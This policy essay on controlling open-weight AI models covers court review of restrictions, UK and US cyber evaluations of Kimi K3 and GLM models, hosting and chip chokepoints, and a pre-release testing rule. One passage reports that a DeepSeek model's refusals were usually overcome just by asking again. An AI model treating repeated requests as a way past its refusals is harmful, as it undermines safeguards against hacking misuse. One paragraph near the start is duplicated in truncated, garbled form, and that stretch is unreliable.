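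For weights, a statute might list the dangerous abilities that justify a refusal and give officials 30 days to test a model. If officials found the model could help someone make a pathogen, they would take the evidence to a judge, who could examine secret material in private. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic provided for none of this, and the Export Control Reform Act keeps most BIS decisions out of court.

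These safeguards would slow officials down, and a mistake in the developer's favour would be permanent. The 30 days should therefore start only when the developer has given testers full access to the finished model. A statute could also let a judge extend the period if the first tests found a serious danger. Published criteria would be worth some delay, because developers would know what to look for in their own tests.

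t would be worth accepting some delay in exchange for published criteria, because they would tell developers what to test for themselves.

The First Amendment also gives little protection to a Chinese company that publishes from Beijing. It could still protect Americans who want to download the files, since the Supreme Court held in 1965 that they have a right to receive publications from abroad. A ban on American releases and a ban on downloading foreign ones would therefore both be challenged in court, but only the ban on releases would stop a model from becoming public.

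### How capable open models have become

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and gets partial credit for intermediate steps.

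Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the previous best open model, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, and an average of 76 per cent for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 on none. Because there were only 41 tasks, Kimi K3's true success rate on similar flaws could still be as high as 9 per cent.

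In the simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It succeeded in one of ten attempts. If that is its true success rate, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But the simulated network had no defenders, and a real company might notice the failed attempts and block the attacker.

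Open models have trailed closed ones by less than a year. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the release dates of models with similar hacking ability. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks, and one released almost seven months earlier on simulated networks. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it used fewer networks than tasks.

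The open models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt at the corporate network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but an attacker could run it 71 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. When DeepSeek's model refused a task, the testers could usually get it to comply just by asking again.

Newer open-weight models still trail the best closed ones. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 on 4 September 2026, and people downloaded it about 410,000 times in less than a month, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that its score on a cyber index from the research group Epoch AI matched those of the best closed models six to seven months earlier. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days open models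 took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

Closed models are still improving quickly. OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the hardest simulated network AISI has built, Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026). If open models stayed four to seven months behind, somebody would publish one with similar abilities in the first half of 2027. AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps. Still, defenders with access to the best closed models should probably plan on having months, not years, to fix their systems.

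### Whether restrictions push users elsewhere

In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that denying people American models drives them to Chinese ones. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after the June 2026 directive and advertised it as free of borders. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have built national models on Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese open models accounted for less than 2 per cent of traffic on the marketplace OpenRouter in late 2024, and for about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026.

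Most of the rise in the OpenRouter figures can't be a reaction to the June directive, which came late and lasted less than three weeks. Graylin and Rosenwasser also blame the earlier controls on chips, which they think pushed Chinese developers to build cheaper models and give them away. But low prices would have attracted customers whatever the US government did. Z.AI must have trained GLM-5.2 before the directive, so only the advertising could have been a response.

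Most of this usage is ordinary business. If a company in São Paulo writes its accounting software with Qwen instead of Claude, Anthropic loses a customer, but no dangerous capability has spread. The argument matters for proliferation if restrictions move dangerous users from a monitored service to an unmonitored one. Determined attackers already have a reason to avoid monitoring, but without the restrictions, less careful ones might have stayed on a hosted service where the provider could catch them, as Anthropic caught the espionage group in 2025.

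Gomes expects that a supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud, would keep more users where somebody can audit them, though people determined to evade oversight would still leave. This is plausible, so the case against restricting weights depends partly on whether governments are willing to pay for the alternative.

Another problem with restricting American open releases is that most of the strongest open models are Chinese. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that such limits would redirect users to Chinese models without slowing China down. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of Hugging Face downloads over the past year. By Raschka's count, blocking Amazon's Ergo in December would have denied attackers little capability, because they could download the more advanced Kimi K3.1 Pro. A restriction would matter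 more if an American model were better at something dangerous than every open model already available.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the US government to make safer open models a national priority instead. That could give lawful users a better choice, but an attacker would pick the most useful model, not the safest. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data could help more, because that is harder to reverse than a trained refusal. Developers could omit most laboratory work on dangerous viruses without spoiling a general-purpose model, but they could not do the same for hacking, because a model that can repair software has learned much of what an attacker needs.

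Countries that rely on foreign open models are less independent than they may appear. Woodward and Rogoyski call open weights a hedge against losing access to American services, but say this hedge is more politically exposed than people assume. Beijing can't take back a model that Singapore has already downloaded, but it could block access to the next one. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the Chinese strategy of giving away weights and selling the products around them to Huawei's strategy in telecoms.

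### Hosting, chips and the decision to publish

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Whether a chokepoint exists depends on what an attacker needs besides the weights.

**Hosting.** The websites that distribute weights are the easiest to regulate, but regulating them is probably the least useful. If Hugging Face removed a model, people who had already downloaded it could share it directly or post it on a site in another country. Regulating companies that run open models for customers is more promising. Few people own enough chips to run Kimi K3, so many who want to use it will pay a host. Governments could require hosts of the most capable models to check their customers and watch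 for attacks, as developers of closed models do. This would restore some of the monitoring lost when the weights were published, and it would raise fewer free-speech problems than banning people from posting the files.

The International Center for Law & Economics similarly argues in *You Can't Export Control the Future* that American policy focuses too much on chips and too little on cloud services, identity checks and monitoring. But a host in a country without such rules could advertise that it doesn't check or monitor its customers. Hosts also can't see how people use smaller models on their own computers, and Gomes notes that developers increasingly publish compressed versions to run on personal computers.

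American officials have considered harsher measures. According to Sharma, they were reportedly weighing liability for companies that host Chinese models, and adding Chinese developers to the Entity List. Foreign organisations on the list generally can't receive American goods or technology without a licence, but the list doesn't restrict what Americans download from them. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, has been on it since January 2025 and has kept publishing leading models.

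An attacker who runs an open model without a hosting company needs chips, but far fewer than the November 2026 rule on remote access is meant to catch. Chip controls can do more to delay future open models than to contain those already released. Just Security credits the controls with gaining time, though nobody knows how far behind Chinese developers would be without them. But AISI found that the gap in hacking ability narrowed while the controls were in force, so the delay has not been growing.

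A government can most effectively prevent the spread of an open model before its release. The release of Kimi K3 shows how this could work. Moonshot offered hosted access on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The British and American institutes published their assessment in between, on 23 July. Eleven days were enough for a useful preliminary test, but no law required Moonshot to wait for the result or act on it.

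A rule could make that interval compulsory. The developer would first offer a new model through its own service. Testers would examine the model with its safeguards removed, and the developer would then publish the weights unless the testers found a specified danger. If they did, the developer could keep the model hosted until defenders had repaired the flaws the model could exploit. The wait might have to be much longer for models that help make pathogens. Even a six-month delay would roughly double the four to seven months that defenders now have.

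The US government has so far excluded open models from its AI risk review. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. Some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) records that Washington "debated a ban and declined it". A review before release would be much less restrictive than a ban, because harmless models would pass it.

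The delay would help defenders only until a developer outside the rule published an equally capable model. If Moonshot waited six months but a competitor released a similar model after two, defenders would gain two months. An American rule alone would achieve little while the leading open models come from China. Beijing is better placed to impose a delay, since its draft already makes developers report new releases of restricted models. It would have to make the licence depend on a safety test, and accept that its companies might lose customers to Mistral or Amazon while they waited.
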